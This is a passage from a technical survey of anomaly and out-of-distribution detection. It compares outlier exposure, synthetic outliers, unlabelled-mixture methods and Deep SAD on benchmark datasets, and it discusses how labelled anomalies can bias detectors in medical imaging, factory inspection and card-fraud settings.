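where the sum runs over the classes c. This loss is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same percentage. If the two-answer biopsy classifier gives a kidney slide 90% for coeliac disease and 10% for normal, the loss is 1.20, while an even split costs 0.69. Training therefore teaches the classifier to be unsure about outliers, and low confidence then serves as the anomaly score.

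A density model needs a different extra loss, max(0, N + log p(x′) − log p(x)), where N is the number of pixels. It penalises the model unless the log-likelihood of the normal image x exceeds that of the outlier x′ by at least N.

The original experiments used small photographs from the web as auxiliary outliers or, for larger images, photographs from about 22,000 ImageNet classes. The test outliers came from other sources. The table compares softmax confidence before and after outlier exposure. FPR95 here means the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers.

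| Ordinary data | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5 | 90.6 | 63.5 | 28.2 |

These were large gains in 2018, although softmax confidence is a weak baseline. The detectors also generalised. A house-number classifier exposed only to natural photographs became better at detecting emojis and letters of the alphabet. The AUROC for a classifier of newsgroup posts rose from 82.7% to 97.7%.

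Outlier exposure also reduced the house-number problem in density models. It raised the AUROC of a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 from 15.8% to 75.8% on house numbers. Glow with the complexity correction did better, reaching 95.0% without using outliers in training.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the choice of outliers mattered. When they used ordinary images with added noise, the classifier memorised the noise and became no better at detecting anything else. Images from a GAN raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, whereas fine-tuning the same network with real photographs raised it to 97.2%. Using 30 classes of outliers worked clearly better than using ten, but 50 were hardly better than 30. The number of outliers mattered less. Many of the experiments used only about 1% of a collection of 80 million web photographs, and using 50,000 made detection only negligibly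 worse.

An alternative is to add "outlier" as an extra class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for photographs of plant disease, treats this as a rough upper limit on performance when the outliers are known and labelled in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with such a class were worse at detecting new outliers than classifiers trained to be unsure.

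### A plain classifier and a one-class version

If the normal data have no class labels, the detector can simply learn to tell normal images from outliers. With y = 1 for normal images and y = 0 for outliers, it minimises the cross-entropy loss

−(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log l(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − l(xᵢ)) ]

where l(x) is the estimated probability that x is normal. An ordinary classifier computes l(x) from a weighted sum of features, so its boundary is flat and the normal side extends without limit. An anomaly unlike anything in training could land deep on the normal side.

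Hypersphere classification (HSC), the one-class version that Liznerski and colleagues tested, uses a round boundary instead. It sets l(x) = exp(−‖φ(x)‖²), where φ(x) is the image's list of features. The loss for a normal image is then ‖φ(x)‖², and the loss for an outlier is

−log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²))

The first term pulls normal images towards zero and the second pushes outliers away. An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 from zero has a loss of 2.35, while one at 3 has a loss of only 0.05. The squared distance is also the anomaly score, so the detector flags images far from zero in any direction. Without outliers, the loss is the same as Deep SVDD's with the centre at zero. The outliers also prevent Deep SVDD's collapse, because a network that maps every image to the centre has an infinite loss on the outliers.

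The table gives average AUROCs on the one-class test for networks trained from scratch. The second column shows the best method without outliers in the comparison by Liznerski and colleagues.

| Normal data | Without outliers | HSC | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 91.6 (CSI) | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 (CSI) | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| Bird species | 59.0 (Deep SVDD) | 83.2 | 84.1 |
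| Textures | 56.8 (Deep SVDD) | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Items of clothing | 86.3 (Deep SVDD) | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 97.6 (Deep SVDD) | 98.2 | 98.4 |

In these tests, the plain classifier matched or beat the one-class version on every dataset except clothing. Researchers had expected it to fail because no sample of outliers can represent everything that is not normal. The gains from adding outliers were small on clothing and digits, and textures remained difficult for both methods.

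Pretraining and outlier exposure can be combined. CLIP alone scored 59.0% on handwritten digits, but fine-tuning it with handwritten letters as outliers raised the score to 96.0%. On textures, fine-tuning with ImageNet photographs as outliers raised the score from 90.2% to 94.6%.

### How many outliers are enough

Liznerski and colleagues varied the number of outliers from one to the full set. On the 30 ImageNet classes, about 256 random photographs were enough for the plain classifier to beat CSI's 91.6%. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021), reported that 64 were enough, but its comparison did not include CSI.

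HSC did better than the classifier when outliers were very scarce, but the classifier overtook it at about eight outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet and the bird images. HSC pulls the normal images together, so even with few outliers it has some basis for detecting unusual images that doesn't depend on the particular outliers used in training.

Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single outlier for each of ten ImageNet classes. With the best outlier, HSC averaged an AUROC of 79.3%, about as good as with 32 random outliers, and the classifier averaged 75.5%. With the worst, the classifier fell to 26.3%, far below chance. But they judged each candidate by its results on the test anomalies, so a laboratory without anomalies could not repeat the search.

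Ruff and colleagues suggest that a few photographs help so much because each one contains many examples of what is not normal, from fine textures to large shapes. When they blurred 64 outliers to remove the fine detail, detection quickly got worse. This is suggestive, but blurring also lets the network separate outliers from normal images by sharpness alone.

Detectors did well with few outliers in tests where the normal data were a single class, such as photographs of aeroplanes. They needed more when Liznerski and colleagues reversed the test and treated all classes but one as normal. Hospital data are probably closer to the reversed test, because normal tissue varies between patients and a detector may also have to accept several common diseases.

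### Where web photographs fail

Factory inspection is the clearest counter-example. Liznerski and colleagues trained detectors on MVTec AD's photographs of intact products, with ImageNet photographs as outliers. Even with the full set of outliers, HSC reached an AUROC of only about 70% and the plain classifier 66%. PatchCore, which uses no outliers in training, reached about 99%. Changing the number of ImageNet photographs made almost no difference.

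A network needs only rough shape or colour to tell a screw from a cat. Once it gives the right answer with 99.9% confidence, its loss is about 0.001, and further training teaches it almost nothing about what an undamaged thread looks like. A million more photographs of animals and vehicles would not change this. In the density ratio from the theory, such photographs contribute hardly any density near intact or damaged screws, so they provide no information about whether damaged screws are more anomalous than intact ones.

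The comparison is somewhat unfair because PatchCore started from a pretrained network and these versions of HSC and the classifier did not. But CutPaste, described below, reached 95.2% on the same photographs without pretraining or outside images, so pretraining cannot explain most of the gap.

This implies that, for subtle disease, outliers should share the organ, stain and scanner of the normal images and differ mainly in the tissue. The difference between duodenal lymphoma and healthy duodenum is more like the difference between a damaged screw and an intact one than between a cat and a screw. The outliers that best fit this description are other rare diseases of the duodenum, but hospitals lack those cases too.

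A detector can also learn the wrong distinction when its training outliers come from another source. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors tend to overfit to differences between the datasets. If all the outlier slides come from another laboratory, a network may learn to recognise that laboratory's scanner. It would then flag harmless slides from a new scanner and miss a lymphoma on a slide from the usual one. Hendrycks and colleagues saw something similar with text, where detection improved significantly after they processed the outliers to look more like the ordinary data.

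Drawing the ordinary data and the stand-in outliers from one source removes this shortcut but makes the task harder. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as ordinary data and 800 others as stand-in outliers. On outliers from other datasets, standard outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 85.8% and an FPR95 of 69.2%, meaning that a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified 69.2% of the other. The paper's own method lowered the FPR95 to 63.6% but also lowered the AUROC to 80.8%.

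### Manufactured outliers

If suitable outliers are not available, engineers can make them from the normal data. Mixture outlier exposure (MixOE) goes halfway, by blending each normal image with an auxiliary outlier. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the blend as

x̃ = λ·x_in + (1 − λ)·x_out

where λ is now the share of the normal image. The blends fill the gap between the two groups, which should help with outliers that differ only slightly from normal. The method assumes that real anomalies lie somewhere along the way from normal images to the chosen outliers.

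**Pasted patches.** Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, use no outside images. They cut a small rectangle from a normal image, sometimes rotate it or change its colours, and paste it back at a random place. A network g then learns to tell the original x from the altered copy CP(x) by minimising the average of

CE(g(x), 0) + CE(g(CP(x)), 1)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. After training, the detector scores new images by the Mahalanobis distance of their features.

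On MVTec AD, with 60 to 391 normal training images per product, learning to predict rotations gave an AUROC of 73.1%, learning to detect pasted rectangles 90.9%, and learning to detect long, thin patches 93.5%. A network that learned to distinguish both kinds of patched image from the originals reached 95.2%. The shape of the patch made a large difference on carpets, where rectangles gave 67.9% and thin patches 94.6%.

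The artificial defects do not have to look real. In a plot of the network's features, they hardly overlapped with the real defects, yet the network separated both from normal images. However, CutPaste assumes that an anomaly is a local break in a regular pattern. In the one-class test on CIFAR-10, where the anomalies were different objects, it reached only 69.4%, against 91.3% for rotation prediction. A disease that changes the whole tissue evenly would also violate this assumption.

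**Blended patches.** Tan, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Outliers with Foreign Patch Interpolation*, adapted the idea to medical scans. They take the same region h from two patients' scans, A and B, and blend them:

A′ᵢ = (1 − α)·Aᵢ + α·Bᵢ  for every pixel i in h

The rest of scan A stays unchanged. The network has to find the patch and estimate α, and this estimate becomes the anomaly score for each pixel. The patch is 10% to 40% as wide as the image, and α varies between 0 and 1, so some of the artificial anomalies are very faint.

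The faint artificial anomalies are important. When Tan and colleagues used only complete swaps, or trained the network only to classify patches as foreign or not, the network failed to generalise to other artificial anomalies. The full method won both parts of a 2020 competition in medical outlier detection.

Its results on real disease were much weaker than on artificial anomalies. On brain scans with artificial anomalies, such as distorted or mirrored spheres of tissue, its AUROC was 93.2%, compared with 50.6% for Deep SVDD. On CT slices with real lesions from many parts of the body, its AUROC was only 64.8%. Four reconstruction methods did worse, scoring between 40.5% and 50.1%, but 64.8% is still too low for a detector to work unaided.

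Part of the drop may come from the harder dataset, but the artificial test also suited the method. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on artificial patches finds similar artificial anomalies relatively easily. The method assumes that a lesion looks like tissue that does not belong in its surroundings, but some lesions may look like normal variation between patients.

Simple blending can also leave visible edges, which a network might learn to detect instead of abnormal anatomy. *Detecting Outliers with Poisson Image Interpolation* (2021) uses smoother blending to reduce this problem in chest X-rays and fetal heart ultrasounds.

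**Synthetic features.** Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, skip images altogether and create outliers in a classifier's feature space. They assume that the features of each class k follow a bell curve with its own mean μ_k and a covariance Σ that all classes share. They draw random points from these curves, keep only the least likely ones and train the network to separate them from real features. The score depends on the energy

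E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x))

where f_k(x) is the classifier's raw score for class k. Training pushes the energy below zero for real data and above zero for the synthetic outliers.

In a test on everyday objects, VOS reached an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for the same kind of energy score without synthetic outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary objects, the share of outliers accepted fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. A later comparison on CIFAR-100 was less favourable to VOS, whose average AUROC of 83.4% was about the same as the 83.9% of a nearest-neighbour method that needs no synthetic outliers.

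VOS relies on real anomalies having features at the edges of the known classes. If the network gives a lymphoma the same features as a typical coeliac biopsy, the synthetic outliers will not help, because none of them lie in the middle of the coeliac class.

### Learning from unlabelled records

Hospitals constantly receive new cases that nobody has sorted for this purpose, and some of these cases are real anomalies. If π is the share of anomalies, the density of the incoming data is

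m(x) = (1 − π)·q(x) + π·a(x)

where q is the density of normal cases and a is the density of anomalies. Suppose a classifier learns to tell incoming cases from certified normal ones. With enough data, it learns the ratio

m(x) / q(x) = (1 − π) + π · a(x)/q(x)

This rises whenever a(x)/q(x) rises, so it ranks cases in the same order as the best possible anomaly score. In theory, a laboratory could therefore learn that ranking without labelling any anomalies.

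In practice, this is difficult when anomalies are rare. The 6,245 Cambridge biopsies include 40 cases of dysplasia or cancer. If the rest are treated as normal, and some feature occurs in 1% of normal biopsies and 10% of these 40, the full set would contain about 66 biopsies with the feature. A purely normal set of the same size would contain about 62. Random variation of about eight either way would hide the difference.

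*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) introduced WOODS, which also uses class labels for the ordinary data. WOODS trains a detector to flag as much of the mixture as possible, provided that it flags only a small share of the labelled ordinary images and still classifies them accurately. SAL (2024) picks likely outliers out of the mixture, then trains a detector on them. Two later methods improve the filtering step.

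Medix (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) filters images by their gradients, which describe how the classifier's weights would have to change to fit each image better.

1. The method trains a classifier on labelled ordinary images and averages their gradients.
2. It computes a gradient for every image in the mixture, using the classifier's own guess as the label.
3. It takes the median of these gradients, one coordinate at a time, and removes the images whose absence would bring the median closest to the ordinary average.
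4. It repeats the third step until further removals make little difference, then trains a detector to tell the removed images from the ordinary ones.

The median is useful because a few extreme values hardly affect it. The numbers 1, 1, 2, 2 and 50 have a mean of 11.2 but a median of 2.

Abbas and colleagues also proved upper bounds on the errors of an ideal version of this filter. The bound on the share of outliers it misses includes the term (1 − π)/(2π), which is greater than 1 whenever π is below a third. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative for mixtures in which anomalies are rare.

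*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. If the ordinary data have K classes, it labels the entire unlabelled mixture of ordinary images and outliers as class K + 1, then trains a classifier on all the data. The ordinary images in the mixture look just like images with other labels, so their loss stays high. The outliers have no such conflict, so their loss falls quickly. Grouping the mixture into two clusters by average loss then separates the outliers from the ordinary images without a threshold. Each training batch contains three labelled images for every unlabelled one, so that the correct labels dominate.

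Geng and colleagues compared these methods on mixtures in which 10% of the images were outliers. In the standard tests, the outliers came from different datasets than the ordinary images. In the harder tests, they came from other classes in the same dataset or a closely related one. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Method | Standard tests | Harder tests | Hardest single test (Tiny ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
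| Outlier exposure | 95.09 | 91.05 | 75.34 |
| WOODS | 97.43 | 91.01 | 78.62 |
| SAL | 99.51 | 95.14 | 86.71 |
| LoD | 99.61 | 97.49 | 91.55 |

These results are impressive, but the mixture contained the same kind of outlier as the test. Abbas and colleagues also tested a mixture with a different kind, using CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, house numbers as the test outliers, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. When the mixture contained house numbers, Medix accepted only 0.16% of the test outliers. When it contained random web photographs instead, Medix accepted 41.3% and WOODS accepted 69.4%. In the same paper's main comparison, a nearest-neighbour method trained without outliers accepted 32.2%. The training set-ups may not match exactly, but the advantage of using a mixture seems to disappear when the mixture lacks the kind of outlier being tested.

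A 10% share is also about 16 times the 0.64% in the Cambridge audit. A hospital could raise the share by collecting cases that doctors found puzzling, but the detector might then learn mainly about diseases that doctors already notice.

### When the normal data are contaminated

The "normal" set may contain anomalies too. If their share is ε, and the anomalies are of the same kind as in the mixture, the classifier learns the ratio

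[(1 − π)·q + π·a] / [(1 − ε)·q + ε·a]

This still rises with a/q as long as π is greater than ε, so in theory the normal set only has to be cleaner than the incoming cases. The signal weakens as the two shares get closer, and with rare diseases it is weak to begin with.

Outlier exposure also detects outliers less well when normal images are mixed in with the training outliers. Geng and colleagues tested this with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. When 90% of the training mixture was outliers, the method accepted 7.1% of outliers in the standard tests. When only 10% was outliers, it accepted 18.9%.

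Even when outliers are manufactured, the normal training data can contain real abnormalities. Tan and colleagues took their normal CT slices from patients with lesions. They removed every slice with a marked lesion and the slices within about 10 mm of it, but the dataset's creators warn that some lesions were never marked. If an unmarked lesion lies outside the blended patch, its pixels have a target of zero, which teaches the network to treat the lesion as normal. Tan and colleagues did not measure how much this lowered their result, but they consider the situation realistic.

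### Which methods still need class labels

Several of these methods do not need examples of real anomalies but do need class labels for the ordinary data.

| Method | Source of outliers | Class labels for ordinary data? |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure on a classifier, MixOE | Auxiliary images | Yes |
| Outlier exposure on a density model | Auxiliary images | No |
| Plain classifier of normal against outlier, HSC | Auxiliary images | No |
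| CutPaste, blended patches | Altered normal images | No |
| VOS | Synthetic features | Yes |
| WOODS, SAL, Medix, LoD | Unlabelled mixture | Yes |

With only one ordinary class, LoD's technique would amount to distinguishing certified normal cases from incoming ones, as in the calculation above. It might work without class labels, but Geng and colleagues tested it only with several classes.

### What outlier exposure costs

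Outliers are easy to collect for everyday photographs but can be harder to collect elsewhere. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting machine faults by sound, where a factory can record healthy machines all day but has few recordings of faults because faults are rare. Du and colleagues add that someone must remove ordinary data from the outlier set. Liznerski and colleagues note that the web collection of 80 million small photographs includes offensive labels, and that outlier images can bias a detector towards treating certain things as anomalous.

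Most methods also have settings that usually require outliers to tune. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ using separate validation outliers. Abbas and colleagues chose two of Medix's settings to maximise its performance on outliers, which a hospital without known anomalies cannot do. The settings made little difference in their one sensitivity test, but that test used house numbers, which are easy to detect. Medix's filtering also took 75 to 91 minutes for about 15,000 images on a powerful graphics processor.

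Outlier exposure can also make the underlying classifier worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that outlier exposure lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier by more than 10% on images with covariate shifts. A hospital using it could get better detection of foreign slides but more wrong diagnoses after a change of scanner.

Finally, a detector may miss outliers that differ from those it trained on. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns of a bias towards the types of outlier seen in training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, outlier exposure improved detection in most tests but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. A laboratory can measure how well its detector recognises the outliers it trained on, but a high score, which it would also have got with the screws and cats, doesn't show that the detector will recognise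 other kinds.

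## Learning from a few real anomalies: fraud, network attacks and machine faults

Banks, network operators and factories usually have records of some real anomalies, such as confirmed frauds, network intrusions or sensor logs from machines that broke down. These records seem worth training on because they are examples of what the detector is supposed to catch. In experiments, training on past incidents has sometimes made detectors better at catching the next one and sometimes taught them to look only for repeats, which is a problem because fraudsters and hackers change their methods and machines can fail in new ways.

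What counts as "a few" varies widely. *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses eight labelled anomalies and describes 30 as common in earlier work. Some of the experiments below used hundreds or thousands.

### Deep SAD

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended Deep SVDD, which trains a network f to place normal data close to a fixed centre c. Their method, Deep SAD, minimises

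(1/(n+m)) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖² + (η/(n+m)) Σ (‖f(x̃ⱼ) − c‖²)^ỹⱼ

plus Deep SVDD's penalty for large weights. The first sum covers n unlabelled examples, which the method assumes are mostly normal. The second covers m labelled examples, where ỹ is +1 for a normal example and −1 for an anomaly. The number η sets how much the labelled examples count, and Ruff and colleagues simply used 1.

For anomalies, the exponent inverts the squared distance from the centre. An anomaly at a squared distance of 0.1 has a loss of 10, while one at 4 has a loss of 0.25, so training pushes anomalies outwards. Ruff and colleagues also tried subtracting the squared distance, but that loss has no lower limit, and training diverged. Including enough anomalies in training also prevents Deep SVDD's collapse, as it does in hypersphere classification. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) notes that the trained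 detector scores new inputs exactly as Deep SVDD does.

Ordinary classifiers tend to rely on members of a class resembling each other, which is reasonable for normal payments but not for frauds. Deep SAD only requires known anomalies to lie far from the centre of the normal data, in any direction, so it should be better at catching new kinds of anomaly.

To test this, Ruff and colleagues treated one of ten image classes as normal and took labelled anomalies from one other class. They then tested on all nine other classes, eight of which were new to the detector. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, averaged over all 90 combinations.

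| Labelled anomalies in the training set | Photographs (CIFAR-10): Deep SAD | Photographs: classifier | Clothing: Deep SAD | Clothing: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1% | 72.6 | 55.6 | 90.0 | 74.4 |
| 5% | 77.9 | 63.5 | 90.5 | 76.8 |
| 20% | 81.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 | 81.4 |

On CIFAR-10, 1% is only about 50 images, but they raised the AUROC by almost 12 points. On clothing images, labels hardly helped Deep SAD, and the classifier did much worse than a detector with no labels. The CIFAR-10 detector was also weak to begin with. CSI needs no anomalies and reached 94.3% on the same one-class test, although with a larger network, which suggests that better features helped more than a thousand labelled anomalies.

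Deep SAD was also sensitive to anomalies in the unlabelled data. When these made up 5% of the unlabelled clothing images, its AUROC fell from 90.5% to 81.5%. Isolation forest, an older label-free method that scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest, fell only from 91.6% to 90.9%. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) later found that Deep SAD did worse than first reported when the anomalies came from several classes.

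Ruff and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a method of this kind is always preferable when some labels are available. Their average results on CIFAR-10 support that advice, but averages can hide differences between kinds of anomaly.

### How labelled anomalies can make detection worse

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured the effect on each kind separately. They set every detector's threshold to flag 5% of normal data by mistake and recorded its recall, which is the share of anomalies it catches. The relative scoring bias between a detector trained only on normal data and one that also trained on labelled anomalies is

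ξ = recall with labelled anomalies − recall without them

A positive ξ means the labels helped, but ξ can also be negative. Suppose normal payments have scores in a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts the threshold at about 1.64. If one kind of fraud has scores with mean 2 and the same spread, the detector catches 64% of it. If training on a different kind of fraud lowers that mean to 1 and leaves the normal scores unchanged, recall falls to 26%, and ξ is −38 points. The validation set needed to estimate ξ reliably grows quickly as anomalies get rarer.

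Ye and colleagues compared six models on pictures of clothing, satellite images of soil and crops, and recordings of mobile-phone radio signals. Two of the models, Deep SVDD and an autoencoder, learn only from normal data. Deep SAD and hypersphere classification extend Deep SVDD to learn from labelled anomalies too. The other two extend the autoencoder by training it to reconstruct known anomalies badly.

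In the clothing test, the training set had 6,000 images of tops as the normal class and 600 images of either shirts or sneakers as labelled anomalies. The table gives recall, in percent, for Deep SVDD (normal images only) and Deep SAD.

| Test anomaly | Tops only | Tops and labelled shirts | Tops and labelled sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9 | 71 | 11 |
| Pullovers | 13 | 90 | 13 |
| Coats | 14 | 92 | 13 |
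| Dresses | 17 | 24 | 16 |
| Bags | 49 | 38 | 80 |
| Trousers | 32 | 7 | 31 |
| Sandals | 30 | 26 | 99 |
| Sneakers | 55 | 12 | 100 |
| Boots | 92 | 29 | 100 |

Training on shirts made the detector very good at catching coats and pullovers, but the share of boots it missed rose from 8% to 71%. Average recall across the eight kinds of clothing other than shirts hardly changed, from 38% to 40%, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the harm done by the labels.

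Labelled sneakers did almost no damage. Ye and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on how much the labels change the score. The network can push sneakers away without changing much else because they look nothing like tops. Shirts look very similar to tops, so the network has to magnify small differences between them, and the features that previously gave boots a high score probably lose influence.

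A detector trained only on normal data misses the anomalies that most resemble that data (it caught 9% of shirts), so a bank would gain most from labelling them. But training on them is also most likely to damage detection of all other anomalies.

Training on an equal mixture of shirts and sneakers helped considerably. The detector caught 91% of coats and 95% of boots, but its recall on trousers fell from 32% to 5%. A more varied set of labelled anomalies therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. Results on the satellite images were similar. When very damp grey soil was the normal class and damp grey soil was the labelled anomaly, recall rose from 45% to 92% on ordinary grey soil but fell from 40% to 19% on soil with plant stubble.

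The labelled sets in these tests were one-tenth the size of the normal training sets, which is far more labelled data than most banks or factories would have. A few labels might do less harm but would probably also help less.

### A classifier that learned to look for blue

Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, examined the problem with handwritten digits in seven colours. They defined red digits and the digit one in any colour as normal, and all other digits as anomalies. A classifier trained on the normal images and only the blue anomalies reached an AUROC of 75%. The same kind of classifier reached 98% when trained with coloured letters as auxiliary outliers instead of the blue anomalies.

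Blue digits made up about a sixth of the anomalies. If the classifier ranked them perfectly, its AUROC on the other five colours was only about 70%.

Two simple rules fit the blue training data equally well. One is to flag anything that is neither red nor a one, and the other is to flag anything blue that is not a one. The training set contains no yellow eights or green fours, so nothing in it favors the broader rule. In the theory's density ratio, both the normal data and the training anomalies have zero density at a yellow eight, so the yellow eight's score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

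Liznerski and colleagues checked this explanation with counterfactuals. They trained a generator to change an anomaly as little as possible until the detector classified it as normal. For the classifier trained on letters, the generator turned digits red or into ones. For the classifier trained on blue anomalies, it produced recognisably normal images only from blue digits, and failed to do so from a cyan five or a yellow eight. This suggests that the classifier had learned to treat blue itself as the sign of an anomaly.

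The result shows that a broad set of easily obtained stand-ins can be more useful than a narrow set of real anomalies, at least when the stand-ins are as similar to the real anomalies as letters are to digits. This is not evidence that a label-free detector would have done better, because Deep SVDD averaged 76.9% over seven versions of the coloured-digit test, about the same as the classifier trained on blue anomalies.

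### Benchmarks in which a few labels help

The evidence in favour of labels comes mainly from tabular data, where each row might describe one payment or one network connection. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 methods on 57 datasets from finance, healthcare, security and other fields. Some methods were label-free, some were ordinary classifiers, and some were designed for data with only a few labels.

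With 1% of the anomalies in the training data labelled, the median AUROC was 75.6% for methods designed for few labels and 60.8% for ordinary classifiers. With 5% labelled, the figures were 81.0% and 72.7%. Most of the methods designed for few labels needed only 1% labelled to beat the best label-free method, while most ordinary classifiers needed 10%. No label-free method was significantly better than all the others, so a bank without labels would also have little basis for choosing one.

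Several of the same researchers ran a larger comparison four years later. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 methods on 61 datasets and reported AUCPR, which averages precision (the share of flags that are right) over all levels of recall. Random scores get an AUCPR roughly equal to the share of anomalies in the data. The table gives results on tabular data, where the median label-free method scored 0.365.

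| Method | 1% of anomalies labelled | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet (designed for few labels) | 0.555 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| Deep SAD (designed for few labels) | 0.379 | 0.568 | 0.752 | 0.813 |
| CatBoost (ordinary classifier) | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| XGBoost (ordinary classifier) | 0.241 | 0.622 | 0.795 | 0.858 |

DevNet trains a network to give labelled anomalies scores far above a reference bell curve. It was the best method in this comparison at 1%, but CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, overtook it by 10%. Deep SAD barely beat the label-free median at 1%, and on images it scored below that median, with 0.268 against 0.360. XGBoost, which also combines decision trees, did much worse than the label-free median at 1%. The benefit of having a few labels therefore depends heavily on the method.

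Yao and colleagues also tested foundation models for tables, such as TabPFN and LimiX. These models take the training rows as context and predict the labels of new rows without further training. With five labelled anomalies, LimiX scored 0.641, against 0.578 for PReNet, a method designed for few labels. The specialised methods remained competitive only with a single labelled anomaly.

Label errors also matter, and labelling normal rows as anomalies did more damage than labelling anomalies as normal. A bank should therefore worry about customers who forget a purchase and report it as fraud, because the detector then learns to treat ordinary payments as fraudulent.

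### Whether future anomalies resemble past ones

ADBench split each dataset at random, with 70% of the rows for training and 30% for testing. If a dataset contains 20 frauds by one gang, about 14 go into the training set and six into the test set, so labels on the 14 help detect the other six. Ye and colleagues instead tested on kinds of anomaly that were absent from training, which is closer to what happens when a new gang appears.

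The clothing results give a rough idea of how much resemblance is enough. For shirts, pullovers and coats, training on shirts raised average recall from 12% to 84%. For bags, trousers and footwear, it lowered average recall from 52% to 22%. If p is the share of future anomalies that resemble the labelled ones, the labels increase the total caught when

72p > 29(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 29%. A bank whose frauds are mostly repeats would pass that test easily. The calculation treats every miss as equally costly, however, and an entirely new fraud may cost more because nobody is watching for it.

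ADBench also contains a test that supports the more cautious view. Han and colleagues built artificial anomalies of four types:

- local: rows that differ from their nearest neighbours
- global: rows scattered across the whole range of values
- dependency: rows whose individual values are normal but do not go together, such as a child's age with a pensioner's discount
- clustered: rows that form a group of their own

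For the first three types, the best label-free method beat most methods that used labels. On local anomalies, only one method with labels ever beat it, and only when more than half of the anomalies were labelled. Methods with labels did clearly better on clustered anomalies, because a few labelled examples from a cluster show what the rest look like. The comparison slightly favours label-free detection, since a user would have to know the type of anomaly in advance to pick the best method. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) had already built benchmarks that varied how rare, difficult and clustered the anomalies were, and found that these choices affect the results.

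In one experiment, Yao and colleagues trained detectors on anomalies far from the normal data, then gradually replaced the test anomalies with new kinds closer to normal. DevNet and similar methods scored highest at first, above even foundation models, but dropped sharply as the share of new kinds rose. CatBoost and the foundation models declined less and soon overtook them. Methods that reconstruct normal data were the most stable, but they scored no better than label-free methods.

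Many methods repeat their few labelled anomalies during training so that the normal data do not outweigh them. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn in *AnoOnly* that this repetition makes the detector overfit to those examples. Their method drops the training loss on normal data and uses those data only to standardise the network's features.

In *FlexTab*, Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues (2026) pretrain a foundation model to detect new kinds of anomaly. They make practice tasks from about 300,000 real tables by treating the rarer values in a column as anomalies. In some tasks, they leave whole kinds of anomaly out of the context examples, so the model has to detect those kinds without having been shown one. They report state-of-the-art anomaly detection but call for better benchmarks. *MacrOData* (2026) may help by offering thousands of tabular datasets, but more datasets will not show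 whether a model can detect new kinds of anomaly if researchers split them at random.

### Card fraud

The best-known public dataset on card fraud contains 284,807 payments by European cardholders over two days in September 2013. Of these, 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. At the 5% false-alarm rate that Ye and colleagues used, a detector would flag more than 14,000 legitimate payments. Even if it caught 90% of the frauds, only about 3% of the payments it flagged would be fraudulent. Raising that share to half would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.16%.

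Benchmark results can hide this problem because anomalies are much more common in benchmark datasets. In the 42 ADBench datasets that *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* uses, anomalies make up between 1% and 35% of the data. If a detector catches 80% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal rows, 90% of its flags are right when 10% of the rows are anomalies, but only 12% are right at the card dataset's fraud rate.

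The card data also cover only two days, which is too short to show how fraudsters adapt. To protect customers, the publishers replaced most of the original details with anonymous combinations of them, so researchers cannot easily tell what a detector has learned.

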